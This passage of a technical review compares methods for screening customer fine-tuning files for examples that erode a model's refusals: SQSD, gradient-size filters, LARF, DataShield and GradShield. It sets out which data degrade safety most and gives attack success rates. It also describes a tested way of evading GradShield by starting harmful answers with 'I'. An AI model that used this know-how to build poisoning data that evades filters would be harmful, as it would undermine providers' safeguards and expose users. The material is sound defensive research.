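He and colleagues had trained models only on the top and bottom of their ranking. The SQSD team split each ranking into five bands of 1,000 examples, from highest scores to lowest, and fine-tuned a separate model on each band for ten epochs with LoRA. They tested the models on CategoricalHarmfulQA, a public set of harmful requests, and judged the answers with the classifier Llama Guard 3. The table shows the ASR after training on each band, with examples scored using the BeaverTails danger direction.

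| Model and dataset | Band 1 (highest scores) | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 | Band 5 (lowest scores) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 50.9% | 19.1% | 18.7% | 7.3% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 79.8% | 57.3% | 37.5% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 65.8% | 27.3% | 25.5% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly | 45.3% | 14.7% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
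| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 30.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The ASR declined at every step in 10 of the 12 settings, including those that used the Aegis direction. Five results would fall in perfect descending order by chance only once in 120 times, so the score distinguishes examples in the middle of the ranking as well as at the ends. Most rival scores did worse on this test, and rankings from Qwen3-8B also worked on larger Qwen3 models.

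Ten out of 12 probably overstates the method's success, though, because the ten include all three settings in which the researchers switched starting weights. If none of the original starting weights had given a steady decline in those settings, the count without switching would have been seven.

On two other sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HEx-PHI, the decline was steady in nine of 12 settings each. One AdvBench result is very odd. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the third band of Alpaca gave an ASR of 76.0%, higher than the 70.0% for the top band, yet the same band gave only 18.7% on the main test. The 76.0% may be a misprint. If it isn't, the ranking can fail badly on some kinds of request.

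The ranking still held when the researchers varied the learning rate, but the amount of damage changed. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a fifth of the rate in the main test, fine-tuning on the top band of Dolly gave an ASR of only 13.9%. A provider can use the score to find which examples in a file are worse than others, but the harm they do also depends on the training settings.

Removing the top fifth of a file may not be enough. For Llama-3.1-8B on Dolly, training on the second band alone gave an ASR of 57.3%, and training on the third gave 37.5%. To keep only the bands that do little harm on their own, a provider would have to throw away three-fifths of the data. Neither the team nor He and colleagues trained on what remains after removing the worst examples.

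### Short answers and large gradients

The researchers tested each part of the method by removing it, using Qwen3-8B, Dolly and the BeaverTails direction. The last column gives the difference in ASR between the top and bottom bands.

| Version of the score | Band 1 | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 | Band 5 | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% | 68.7 |
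| Without normalisation | 13.1% | 31.6% | 41.3% | 16.9% | 0.6% | 12.5 |
| Danger direction only | 68.4% | 21.3% | 5.8% | 16.4% | 3.8% | 64.5 |
| Safety direction only | 27.1% | 12.0% | 12.4% | 9.5% | 6.2% | 20.9 |

The danger direction alone produces most of the gap. Dropping the safety direction narrows the gap by only four points and puts band 4 out of order, which could be noise, since the table gives no spread over repeated runs. He and colleagues, by contrast, had found their safe anchor essential. A full training run on 3,000 harmful examples may give a cleaner direction than ten gradients do, leaving less for a safe comparison to correct.

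Dropping normalisation nearly ruins the ranking, and the most damaging examples end up in the middle band. The cause is the bias towards short answers described earlier. Answers in the top band of the unnormalised ranking average only 12 tokens. The SQSD paper traces part of the effect to the loss on two particular tokens.

The first token of an answer is hard to predict because a reply can open in many ways. In a short answer, the end marker is also hard to predict because the model predicts more text. Suppose those two tokens each have a loss of 6 and every other token has a loss of 1. A four-token answer then has an average loss of 3.5, and a 40-token answer has 1.25. In Dolly, answers of 4 to 9 tokens had losses between 2 and 12, while those of 40 to 49 tokens mostly had losses between 1 and 4. Higher losses tend to produce larger gradients, so short answers tend to get larger unnormalised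 scores.

When the researchers ranked Dolly by answer length alone, the band with the shortest answers, averaging three tokens, gave the lowest ASR, at 1.8%, so being short did not make an answer dangerous here.

### Is gradient size itself a warning sign?

SQSD deliberately discards the size of the gradient, but Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* that size is the useful part. They suggest that a safety-trained model is like a stretched spring, and that fine-tuning lets it return towards its behaviour before safety training. An example with a large gradient has an answer far from what the safety-trained model would write, so training on it should move the model further back towards that earlier behaviour.

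They tested this by fine-tuning two models on different selections of 3,000 examples from Dolly. The table shows the ASR on AdvBench.

| Training data | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Gradients closest to the median | 5.8% | 4.9% |

During training, their filter excludes examples with unusually high or low loss from each batch, then keeps the fifth of the batch whose gradients are closest to the median size. They applied it while training models on Dolly, school maths, medical questions and reading comprehension in turn. Averaged over the four stages and three seeds, Qwen2.5-7B had an ASR of 10.2%, compared with 31.1% when trained on a random fifth of the data and 36.7% when trained on all of it.

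The comparison with random data shows that the benefit does not come just from training on less data. However, the results vary widely. For Llama-3.1-8B, the ASR was 18.3% with the filter (standard deviation 17.3 points) and 31.9% with random selection (standard deviation 23.3), although much of that spread comes from differences between the four stages. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients instead lowered the ASR a little further in all three models, but also lowered average task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

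Gradient size is closely related to answer length in this experiment too. The examples with the largest gradients had answers averaging 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for moderate gradients and 201.7 for small ones. Many were classification tasks or questions with brief factual answers. Bach and colleagues describe them as format mismatches, in which a model that usually gives long answers has to learn to give short ones. Some customers fine-tune a model specifically to produce one-word labels. If their file also contains longer answers, the filter could remove much of what they are paying for the model to learn.

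The two teams report conflicting results on the same dataset, Dolly. Bach and colleagues found that its examples with large gradients and short answers did the most damage. The SQSD team found that a top band with equally short answers did less harm than the two bands below it. The teams used different models, training settings and test requests, and an unnormalised SQSD score mixes gradient size with direction, so neither result refutes the other. But if the danger of a large gradient depends this much on the setup, screening by gradient size alone is risky.

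Some evidence from Bach and colleagues also suggests that the direction of the gradient matters. They tried gradient clipping, which keeps every example but caps the size of the gradient at each step. The best cap gave an ASR of 31.2% on Qwen2.5-7B, far worse than the 10.2% from filtering. They conclude that which examples produce the large gradients matters more than the size itself. The test is weaker than it looks because their optimiser, a variant of Adam, rescales gradients anyway, so a cap may have barely changed the actual steps.

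They also checked whether large gradients point back towards the weights the model had before safety training. In parts of the final layer, large gradients did so slightly more than moderate ones. For one component of a Qwen2.5 model, the average cosine was 0.119 for large gradients and 0.104 for moderate ones, counting only the 1,000 weights that safety training had changed most. The middle layers showed no difference. Gradient size and direction are therefore somewhat related, but the relationship is too weak to explain much of the damage.

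Guo and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, although they ranked Alpaca by similarity to harmful gradients, not by SQSD. On Llama-3.1-8B, the 100 examples with the lowest scores on Guan and colleagues' measure, which combines gradient size with answer length, gave an ASR of 66.7%, compared with 52.7% for the lowest by similarity and 76.2% for random examples. When the model was first given extra training on 10,000 safety examples, the size-based selection did worse than random, with an ASR of 70.6% against 63.4%, while the lowest by similarity gave 54.6%. Selecting by direction did better both times, but under this harsh training neither selection left the model close to safe.

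## Scoring examples by the model's internal activations

Activation scores require only a forward pass on each example, without the backward pass that gradient scores need. An activation ranking by He and colleagues gave mixed results. It used activations from the end of the network and compared examples only with harmful ones. Two later methods, LARF and DataShield, use a middle layer and compare examples with both harmful examples and refusals.

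### Why reading costs less than training

A model processes text in a forward pass, in which each layer turns the previous layer's vectors into new ones. Computing a gradient adds a backward pass, which works back from the loss to find how each weight should change. The backward pass takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so computing a gradient takes about three times as much as computing an activation. It also takes more memory, because the computer has to keep results from every layer until the backward pass uses them. If an activation score uses a vector from the middle of the network, the later layers don't have to run.

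Activation vectors are also far smaller than gradients. In Llama-3.1-8B an activation has 4,096 numbers, so storing one vector for each of Alpaca's roughly 52,000 examples takes about 0.4 gigabytes. A gradient over all 8 billion weights takes about 16 gigabytes for a single example, so gradient methods usually compress their vectors. For example, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers.

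### Finding the layer that most affects refusals

In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (LARF), Li, Li and colleagues (2025) first look for the layer that most influences whether the model refuses. They use an uncensored version of Llama-3.1-8B to generate 110 harmless instructions with dangerous-sounding verbs, such as "kill time". Safety-trained models sometimes refuse such requests by mistake, so a small change to the model can easily change whether it refuses.

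The researchers multiply the attention and feed-forward weights of one layer by 1.1 and count the refusals, then do the same with 0.9. They repeat the test with 1.2 and 0.8. If *c*⁺ is the number of refusals with layer *l* strengthened and *c*⁻ the number with it weakened, the layer's sensitivity is

$$k_l = \max_{\alpha \in \{0.1,\,0.2\}} \frac{c_l^{+}(\alpha) - c_l^{-}(\alpha)}{\alpha}$$

In Llama-3-8B, layer 13 had the highest sensitivity, at 370. That corresponds to a difference of 37 refusals when the weights change by 10%, or 74 when they change by 20%. Layer 13 was also the most sensitive in Llama-3.1-8B, while layer 18 was the most sensitive in Qwen2.5-7B. Changes above 20% made many layers behave erratically, so the test works only with small changes.

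For a Llama model, the search covers layers 11 to 31 with four settings each, which produces 84 altered models and 9,240 short answers. A provider would run the search once for each model it serves. To check the choice of layer, Li and colleagues ranked Alpaca with each of those layers and trained Llama-3-8B on the top 1,000 examples from each ranking. Training on the examples from the layer 13 ranking damaged the model's safety the most on all three sets of harmful requests.

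### Comparing examples with answered and refused requests

LARF's reference sets contain 100 harmful requests, five from each of 20 categories. One set pairs them with harmful answers and the other with refusals. The researchers take the activation at the end marker of each answer and average it over each set. An example with activation *r* then gets the score

$$\text{score} = \cos(r,\ r_{\text{answered}}) - \cos(r,\ r_{\text{refused}})$$

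This has the same form as the two-anchor gradient score, and comparing with refusals again improves the ranking. Because the end marker comes last, its vector can reflect anything in the answer, whereas He and colleagues' gradient score uses only the first ten tokens.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned three models with LoRA on 1,000 examples from the top or bottom of each ranking. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on DirectHarm4, a set of requests about malware, drugs, phishing and disinformation, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge.

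| Model and dataset | Before fine-tuning | 1,000 random examples | 1,000 highest scores | 1,000 lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Alpaca | 11.25% | 25.00% | 52.00% | 0.75% |
| Llama-3-8B, Dolly | 11.25% | 55.25% | 79.25% | 7.50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 13.25% | 22.50% | 49.50% | 0.25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 13.25% | 54.00% | 84.00% | 3.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca | 9.25% | 27.50% | 44.50% | 0.25% |
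| Qwen2.5-7B, Dolly | 9.25% | 50.50% | 83.75% | 9.50% |

In every row, training on the highest-scoring examples produced a much higher ASR than training on the lowest-scoring ones. In five of the six rows, training on the lowest-scoring examples reduced the model's ASR from its level before fine-tuning.

Some of this may come from answer length. For Llama-3-8B on Dolly, the highest-scoring answers averaged 320 tokens and the lowest-scoring ones 14. A model trained on 14-token answers may respond to harmful requests too briefly for a judge to count the response as harmful. Comparing examples with equally long answers would show how much length matters, but the LARF experiments don't include that comparison.

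Li and colleagues also tested LARF as a filter, on sets of 10,000 coding, medical and maths examples. They removed the 2,000 highest-scoring examples from each set and trained on the rest, with random removal as the control. This time GPT-4o judged the answers, and the ASR counts only answers it gave its highest harm rating.

| Model | Coding: random → LARF | Medical: random → LARF | Maths: random → LARF |
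|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 28.00% → 22.00% | 29.25% → 28.75% | 18.75% → 18.00% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.50% → 10.25% | 11.00% → 10.25% | 14.50% → 14.50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.50% → 31.50% | 25.75% → 20.50% | 26.25% → 25.50% |

The filter hardly affected performance on the customer's task, but it improved safety only slightly, by an average of 2.7 points over random removal and by at most 0.75 on maths. These runs trained only two of the attention matrices in each layer, so there was probably less damage to prevent. On the medical data, the improvement for the much larger Llama-3-70B was also only 0.75 points.

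Scoring Alpaca with Llama-3.1-8B took half an hour on one A100 GPU and used 18.4 gigabytes of memory. The same researchers found that the two-anchor gradient method took three hours on four A100s.

### Subtracting the answer the model would have given

LARF does not account for what the model would have written without fine-tuning. If a customer's file contains a helpful answer about baking, and the model would already have given much the same answer, training on it should change little. Fraser and colleagues found that training a model on its own answers did far less damage, which supports this. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores the difference between the answer in the dataset and the model's own answer.

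They take 100 openly harmful requests from Qi and colleagues' collection and pair each with a harmful answer and a refusal. For each answer, they average the activations over all its tokens. The compliance direction at layer *l* is the difference between the two group averages:

$$v_l = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} h_l(x_i, y_i^{\text{accept}}) - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} h_l(x_i, y_i^{\text{refuse}})$$

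Here *h* is the average activation for request *x* and answer *y*.

To choose a layer, the researchers check how cleanly this direction separates the two kinds of answer. For this step only, they use the activation at the last token of the answer. Their compliance-aware score (CAS) is the share of the variation along *v* that lies between the groups:

$$\text{CAS} = \frac{\text{variation between groups}}{\text{variation between groups} + \text{variation within groups}}$$

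Suppose two harmful answers fall at 4 and 6 along the direction, and two refusals fall at 1 and 3. The group averages are 5 and 2, and the overall average is 3.5. The variation between groups is 4 × 1.5² = 9 and the variation within them is 4 × 1² = 4, so the CAS is 9/(9 + 4), or about 0.69. If the harmful answers fell at 4.9 and 5.1 and the refusals at 1.9 and 2.1, the CAS would be almost 1.

DataShield's highest scores were at layer 14 in both Llama models and layer 19 in Qwen2.5-7B, each one layer higher than LARF's choice. LARF numbers its layers from 0 and uses the output of the chosen layer. If DataShield counts the input to the first layer as 0, the two methods chose the same layer in all three models. This agreement is reassuring because LARF found its layer by altering weights and measuring the effect on refusals, while DataShield only compared activations. DataShield's search also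 takes less work because it doesn't require altering models or generating new answers.

With *v* scaled to length 1, the compliance shift score of an example is

$$\text{CSS} = \big(h(y') - h(y)\big)\cdot v$$

where *y′* is the target answer in the customer's file and *y* is the model's own answer. If *v* is (0.6, 0.8), the target answer has activation (3, 2) and the model's own has (1, 1), the difference is (2, 1) and the score is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. An answer identical to the model's own scores 0.

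Averaging over the whole answer can hide a short harmful passage. If 5 tokens in a 200-token program move by 8 along the compliance direction and the rest don't move, the average moves by only 0.2. Pan and colleagues found a similar problem with gradients, where neutral words in long unsafe answers obscured the harmful parts. A later version of their work, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, extends the argument to activations.

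### A shortcut for the model's own answer

The exact score requires the model to write an answer to every request in the file. Writing a 300-token answer takes about 300 sequential steps, while reading a finished one takes a single pass. Zhang and colleagues avoid generating answers by replacing *h*(*y*) with the activation at the last token of the prompt.

Using the last prompt token in place of the model's own answer preserves the ranking if it introduces the same error for every example. Suppose target answers A and B fall at 5 and 4 along the compliance direction, and the model's own answers fall at 4 and 2. Subtracting the model's own answers from the targets gives exact scores of 1 and 2, so B is the riskier example. If the last prompt tokens fall at 1 and −1, each three below the model's own answer, the scores become 4 and 5, and B still ranks higher. But if both tokens fall at 1,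 the scores are 4 and 3, and A wrongly ranks above B.

The researchers support the shortcut with a correlation test. They took 100 or 200 requests from each of seven datasets, along with replies that either complied or refused. GPT-4 rated how fully each reply complied with its request. The researchers averaged the ratings and the shift scores over each dataset, and the two sets of averages had a correlation above 0.9 in all three models.

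That is weak support for ranking the examples in one file. The test never compares the shortcut with the exact score. Averaging 200 examples also shrinks random scatter about 14-fold, so the averages can line up almost perfectly even if the individual scores are very noisy. The replies also included both refusals and compliance, which are easy to tell apart. For Alpaca and Dolly, the researchers used stock phrases such as "Sure! Allow me to" and "I cannot comply with that". Nearly every answer in a typical customer's file complies, so the score has to distinguish between compliant answers, and this test provides little evidence of whether it can.

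Training experiments give better evidence. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the highest shift scores gave an ASR of 47.0% on DirectHarm4, compared with 26.25% for random examples and 0.75% for the lowest-scoring ones. On Dolly the rates were 84.75%, 21.5% and 3.25%. The shortcut can therefore separate more harmful examples from less harmful ones at the extremes of its ranking, although, as with LARF, the highest-scoring answers were also much longer.

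### Recognising harm and complying anyway

DataShield is based on Zhang and colleagues' theory that fine-tuning on harmless data weakens safety by making a model more inclined to comply with requests in general, even though it still recognises harmful ones. If they are right, a filter should flag examples that increase compliance, whatever their subject.

To test this, they built a second direction from the difference between activations for harmless and harmful requests. In the middle layers of Llama-3-8B, it was nearly perpendicular to the compliance direction, so a model could in principle change along one without changing along the other. They then compared the model's activations on the DirectHarm4 requests before and after fine-tuning on harmless data. The activations moved slightly towards the harmless side of the new direction and much further towards compliance. In a two-dimensional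 plot, harmful and harmless requests formed separate groups both before and after fine-tuning.

Comparing the two movements requires care, because a distance of 1 along one direction may affect the model's behaviour much more than the same distance along the other. Separate groups in a plot also show only that the model still holds the information, and it might use it less. The researchers report this analysis for just one model, and they don't try to restore refusals by pushing its activations back along the compliance direction, which would test cause more directly. Still, Guo and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion, so the theory is plausible.

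### Removing a fifth of the data

Zhang and colleagues drew 10,000 random examples each from Alpaca and Dolly, removed the 20% with the highest shift scores, and trained on the rest. The table shows the ASR of Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of harmful requests.

| Training data | DirectHarm4 | HarmBench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.0% | 9.5% | 7.9% |
| Alpaca, unfiltered | 61.75% | 47.5% | 34.5% |
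| Alpaca, top 20% removed | 32.5% | 14.5% | 10.3% |
| Dolly, unfiltered | 80.5% | 80.0% | 59.7% |
| Dolly, top 20% removed | 47.0% | 37.5% | 17.9% |

On DirectHarm4, the filter prevented 58% of the increase on Alpaca and 48% of the increase on Dolly. This is a much larger benefit than in LARF's own filtering test, but the model trained on filtered Dolly still answered nearly half of the harmful requests, more than four times the original rate. The lowest-scoring 1,000 Dolly examples produced an ASR of only 3.25%, so much of the remaining harm must come from the middle of the ranking. The bands in the SQSD experiments followed the same pattern.

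The experiment has no control that removes examples at random, so some of the improvement may come from training on fewer examples. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because the other filters removed just as many examples and left higher rates. A bigger omission is that the researchers didn't measure how well the filtered models did the task they were trained for, so a provider can't tell from these results how much removing 2,000 examples would hurt performance on the customer's task.

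On Alpaca, the filter cut the DirectHarm4 rate from 61.75% to 26.75% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 23.75% to 14.25% for Llama-3-8B. The Dolly results for these two models are less trustworthy because the three rates listed for Qwen2.5-7B without filtering also appear as another method's results for Llama-3-8B. This is almost certainly a copying error.

Scoring 10,000 Alpaca examples with DataShield took half an hour on one L40 GPU.

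### Comparing a whole dataset with the safety data

A provider could also use activations to estimate the risk of a whole file. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) compared a customer's dataset with the data from the model's original safety training. They found that the more similar the two were, the more safety the model lost in fine-tuning.

This suggests that a provider with several safety-trained versions of a model could handle a risky file without removing any examples, by fine-tuning the version whose safety data least resembles the customer's data. The provider would need access to the safety data, which the model's developer has but a company hosting someone else's open model often doesn't.

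The result doesn't necessarily conflict with LARF, in which similarity to refusals lowers an example's risk score. LARF compares individual examples with two opposite kinds of answer, while Hsiung and colleagues compare whole datasets. A fine-tuning dataset could resemble the safety data because it covers similar subjects or because it contains refusals. These should affect safety quite differently, so a single similarity figure can't replace scores for individual examples.

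### Does an activation shift measure the effect of training?

An activation score describes the model before training, so it can only predict what training will do. DataShield's score would be the same whether a customer trained for one epoch or ten, although the damage would probably differ. A gradient score has a similar limitation, but it at least estimates the weight change from the first step. An activation score also assumes that training will move the model towards the internal state it has while reading the target answer.

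*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) tests a similar assumption on a wider range of behaviour. The paper tries to predict how fine-tuning changes a model's ranking of 265 values, such as playfulness or sensitivity about mental health. For ordinary fine-tuning, its method subtracts the activations of the model's own answers from those of the answers in the dataset, then projects the difference onto a direction for each value. The predictions mostly correlated with the actual changes, but the paper describes its results as "somewhat inconclusive". Text embeddings, which represent a text's content without using the model under study, often predicted the changes equally well, but they failed on a dataset of buggy code, where activations gave a moderate correlation. That is a point in favour of using activations for screening, since bad code is the kind of data whose effects are hard to see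 from its text.

The same paper warns against interpreting a projection on its own. A direction built from a few examples can contain a generic component that almost any dataset would align with, such as a tendency towards longer answers. Within one file, this component does no harm if it adds the same amount to every score. But a provider that blocks every example above a fixed score could block ordinary data from one customer and pass worse data from another.

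They also trained a model on 16,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, then repeated the training with the preferences reversed. The activation differences were the same size in both runs, but the model's values changed more when the data pushed it towards safety. The effect of a shift in activations therefore depends partly on what the model has already learned, which the shift's size does not reflect.

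OpenAI compared models before and after they became misaligned, and ranked their internal features in two ways. Ranking features by their estimated effect on the model's output found more that could steer its behaviour than ranking them by how much their activation had changed. Some large changes in activation evidently have little to do with that behaviour.

Filtering experiments test the prediction more directly, but their results conflict. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *In-the-Wild Model Organisms*, traced a fault in the open model OLMo 2, which complied with dangerous requests when they came with a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Removing the training data that their activation method ranked highest reduced the behaviour by 63% after retraining. The method also outperformed gradient attribution at less than a tenth of the cost. But *data filtering works a lot worse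 than you would expect* (2026) reports that filters aimed at broad behaviours, including activation-based filters, often did worse than removing examples at random. Unlike a provider screening a new upload, Xiao and Aranguri knew which fault they were looking for and had a trained model that showed it.

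## GradShield: filtering customer data inside a fine-tuning service

Xiao and Aranguri could trace a known fault because they had a trained model that showed it. A fine-tuning company can get such a model by training on the customer's whole file and testing the result, which is GradShield's first step. Hu and colleagues combine this test with a gradient score in a procedure that also determines how much data to remove and when to turn the customer away.

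### From first training run to release or rejection

The provider trains the model on all the customer's data and tests it on harmful requests. If the model passes, the customer gets it and the provider never scores the examples, so a file that does no measurable harm loses no data to false alarms.

If the model fails, the provider discards it and scores every example using the original weights. It removes the examples that score above a threshold, trains a fresh copy of the original model on the rest, and tests this copy for safety and for performance on the customer's task. If the copy passes both tests, the provider gives it to the customer. Otherwise, the provider moves the threshold and trains again.

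Suppose the first threshold removes 100 of 1,000 examples and the model is still unsafe. The provider lowers the threshold, which now removes 250. If this model is safe but does the customer's job badly, the next threshold falls somewhere in between. After a set number of rounds without success, the provider rejects the job. (The published pseudocode seems to contain a slip here. After a failed usefulness test it would also drop the lowest-scoring examples, which are the safest ones.)

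The usefulness test requires a way to measure how well the model performs the customer's task. A provider could hold back part of the customer's data for evaluation, as OpenAI already advises customers to do. But if the held-back data also contains bad examples, a properly filtered model will do worse on it because it hasn't learned to imitate them.

### A score built from two words

Before a model chooses its next token, it gives every possible token a raw number called a logit, which it then converts into a probability. GradShield takes one harmful request and looks at the logits for the first word of the reply. Its stand-in for safety is

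$$S = \text{logit}(\text{"I"}) - \text{logit}(\text{"Sure"})$$

"I" usually begins a refusal such as "I cannot help with that", and "Sure" usually begins a harmful answer. The score of a training example *z* is

$$\text{score}(z) = -\langle g(z), \nabla S\rangle$$

where *g*(*z*) is the example's gradient, including any rescaling by the training algorithm, and ∇S is the direction in which *S* rises fastest. The minus sign gives high scores to examples that push *S* down.

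Suppose a model has two weights, with *g*(*z*) = (3, −1) and ∇S = (−2, 1). The inner product is −7, so the score is 7, and one training step at a learning rate of 0.01 lowers *S* by about 0.07. If *S* starts at 5, the model goes from being about 148 times as likely to begin with "I" as with "Sure" to being about 138 times as likely.

This is closer to He and colleagues' two-anchor score than it looks. The difference between two logits equals the difference between the losses on the two words, so the score can also be written as

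$$\text{score}(z) = \langle g(z), g(\text{"Sure"})\rangle - \langle g(z), g(\text{"I"})\rangle$$

GradShield therefore uses one-word harmful and safe anchor answers, and one request instead of ten. It doesn't divide the gradients by their length, although He and colleagues and the SQSD team both found that raw inner products give short answers scores that are too high.

The evidence for using the two words comes from tracking models' replies as harmful fine-tuning made them less safe. Before fine-tuning, "I" was the most likely first word in reply to every harmful request tested on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and to about 85% of them on Qwen2.5-7B. Harmful training replaced it with "Sure" within 10 to 15 steps for Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5, and within 20 to 25 for Llama-2. *S* began to fall at about the time the attack success rate (ASR) began to rise.

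A customer might try to fool the score by starting harmful answers with "I". Hu and colleagues tested this by putting "I can help with this." in front of every harmful answer. Training on the unfiltered data gave an ASR of 100%, and filtering with GradShield cut it to 7%. Learning to comply evidently raises the logit of "Sure" even when the training answers never use the word. A provider would still need to check the two words for each model it serves, and a model that writes out its reasoning before answering might begin with neither.

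To check whether a single harmful request is enough, the researchers scored 500 examples from five datasets with each of ten requests from AdvBench. Scores from one request correlated at 0.92 with the average from the other nine. However, as in DataShield's correlation test, the examples included groups that are easy to tell apart (here, plainly harmful answers and dialogue summaries), so the order within each dataset could still be unreliable. The safety test also used AdvBench, so the result doesn't show that one request can represent very different kinds of harm.

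### How close the score comes to leave-one-out

Hu and colleagues derive their score from the leave-one-out ideal, in which the provider would train with and without each example. For a run of *n* steps with a small learning rate η, they prove that

$$\text{effect}(x) = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[-\langle g(x), \nabla S\rangle\big] + O(n\eta^2)$$

The average is over the weights the model passes through during training and over the requests in the safety test. The last term is an error that grows no faster than *n*η². The main term is proportional to η, so the error relative to it grows with *n*η. The approximation is therefore least reliable for long runs at high learning rates, which also tend to do the most damage.

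The working version takes two more shortcuts by using only the original weights and one request. Scoring at the original weights avoids the saturation problem of leave-one-out, because a model that hasn't yet trained on any harmful examples can still show the effect of each.

### Fitting one or two bell curves

GradShield sets a threshold for each file from that file's scores, because a fixed threshold would suit some files and not others. It fits a single bell curve to the scores, then a mixture of two. If two curves fit much better, it assigns each example to one of the two groups and removes everything above the highest score in the lower group. Otherwise, it removes examples that score more than two standard deviations above the mean.

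Suppose harmless examples score around 0 and harmful ones around 6, each with a standard deviation of 1. With 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful examples, a single curve fitted to all the scores has a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 1.99. The threshold is about 4.5, which would catch 93 of the 100 harmful examples. But if half the file is harmful, the mean is 3, the standard deviation is 3.16 and the threshold is 9.3, so the filter would remove almost nothing. Fitting two curves instead would put the boundary near 3 and separate the groups almost perfectly.

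The one-curve rule is less suited to ordinary data that weaken a model's refusals without containing a distinct harmful group. In a perfect bell curve, 2.3% of the scores lie more than two standard deviations above the mean, which would be about 1,200 of Alpaca's 52,000 examples. In the SQSD experiments, the second and third fifths of some rankings caused substantial damage, so removing 2.3% would probably leave the model unsafe. GradShield would then have to lower the threshold over several rounds. Hu and colleagues scored a sample of Alpaca but did not train on it, so their tests don't cover this case.

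### Results against content filters

The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B and files of 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 bad examples. One set of bad examples paired harmful requests with harmful answers. Another came from conversations, some of them toxic, in which people had tried to provoke a model. The third used identity-shift examples like those of Qi and colleagues, which contain no harmful answers.

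All runs used LoRA. The identity-shift runs lasted five epochs and the others lasted three. The identity-shift results are averaged over five random seeds. The table shows the ASR on 100 AdvBench requests, with the standard deviation where runs were repeated. SafeInstr, a rival defence, adds 100 safety examples to the customer's file without removing any data.

| Defence | Harmful answers | Provocative conversations | Identity shift |
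|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 16% | 75% ± 11.6 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 75% | 21% | 29% ± 13.5 |
| Llama Guard | 7% | 11% | 53% ± 25.4 |
| SafeInstr | 93% | 0% | 8% ± 3.6 |
| GradShield | 1% | 6% | 1% ± 0.8 |

On openly harmful answers, Llama Guard and GradShield differ by six requests out of 100, and no measure of the spread across repeated runs is available. A good content filter may do as well as GradShield on such data.

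The identity-shift results give a much better reason to use an effect score. The ASR was 53% with Llama Guard, 29% with OpenAI's filter and 1% with GradShield. The spread for Llama Guard was so wide that it may have helped very little. The ASR here is a crude measure because it counts every reply without a refusal phrase, but a GPT-4.1 judge's scores put the three defences in the same order. On a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), the average was 3.75 without a defence, 2.98 with Llama Guard, 1.92 with OpenAI's filter and 1.01 with GradShield.

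Removing the examples that OpenAI's filter flagged cut the ASR by 46 points, which is too much to attribute to random seeds. This is odd because Hu and colleagues also report that the filter's scores completely failed to distinguish identity-shift examples from harmless ones. The number of examples each filter removed might explain the result, but the paper doesn't report it.

SafeInstr did nearly as well as GradShield on identity-shift data and slightly better on the provocative conversations, without scoring any examples. It failed almost completely on openly harmful answers, so a provider might combine it with a content filter. Hu and colleagues did not test that combination, which would be a stronger baseline for GradShield than either method alone.

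GradShield also worked when the researchers mixed the harmful answers with other kinds of useful data. The ASR fell from 99% to 5% with news classification, from 97% to 0% with school maths, and from 96% to 4% and 99% to 5% with two sets of science questions. News labels and multiple-choice answers are usually very short, so the missing length correction did not ruin the filter. But separating these short answers from openly harmful ones is easier than ranking harmless examples against one another. Results were similar on Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, with an ASR of 0% or 1% after filtering.

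OpenAI's filter left from 52% to 98% in the same four tests. A content filter judges each example separately, so it should remove much the same harmful examples whatever they are mixed with. The few it misses can evidently do much more damage in some files than in others, so the share of harmful examples caught is a poor guide to the safety of the finished model.

### How many useful examples does it remove?

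Hu and colleagues measured usefulness by how well the model did its task. For dialogue summaries they used ROUGE, which measures the overlap in wording between the model's summary and a reference. The score rose from 0.34 before fine-tuning to 0.53 afterwards, with or without GradShield. On the other tasks, accuracy with filtering ranged from 3 points lower to 4 points higher than without it, which is within the noise of a 100-question test.

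That is good news for customers with similar tasks, but it is little evidence of how often GradShield removes harmless examples by mistake. In another experiment, the researchers varied the share of harmful examples in a file of 1,000. A model trained on a file with 900 dialogue summaries scored 0.52, and one trained on a file with only 100 scored 0.51. GradShield could therefore have removed most of the useful examples without noticeably lowering the score, and the paper doesn't report how many it removed. This matters to customers whose files include a few rare but important cases, because GradShield could remove those without changing the average score.

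### Files that are mostly harmful

The same experiment tested GradShield on heavily contaminated files.

| Harmful share of the file | ASR unfiltered | After one round | After two rounds |
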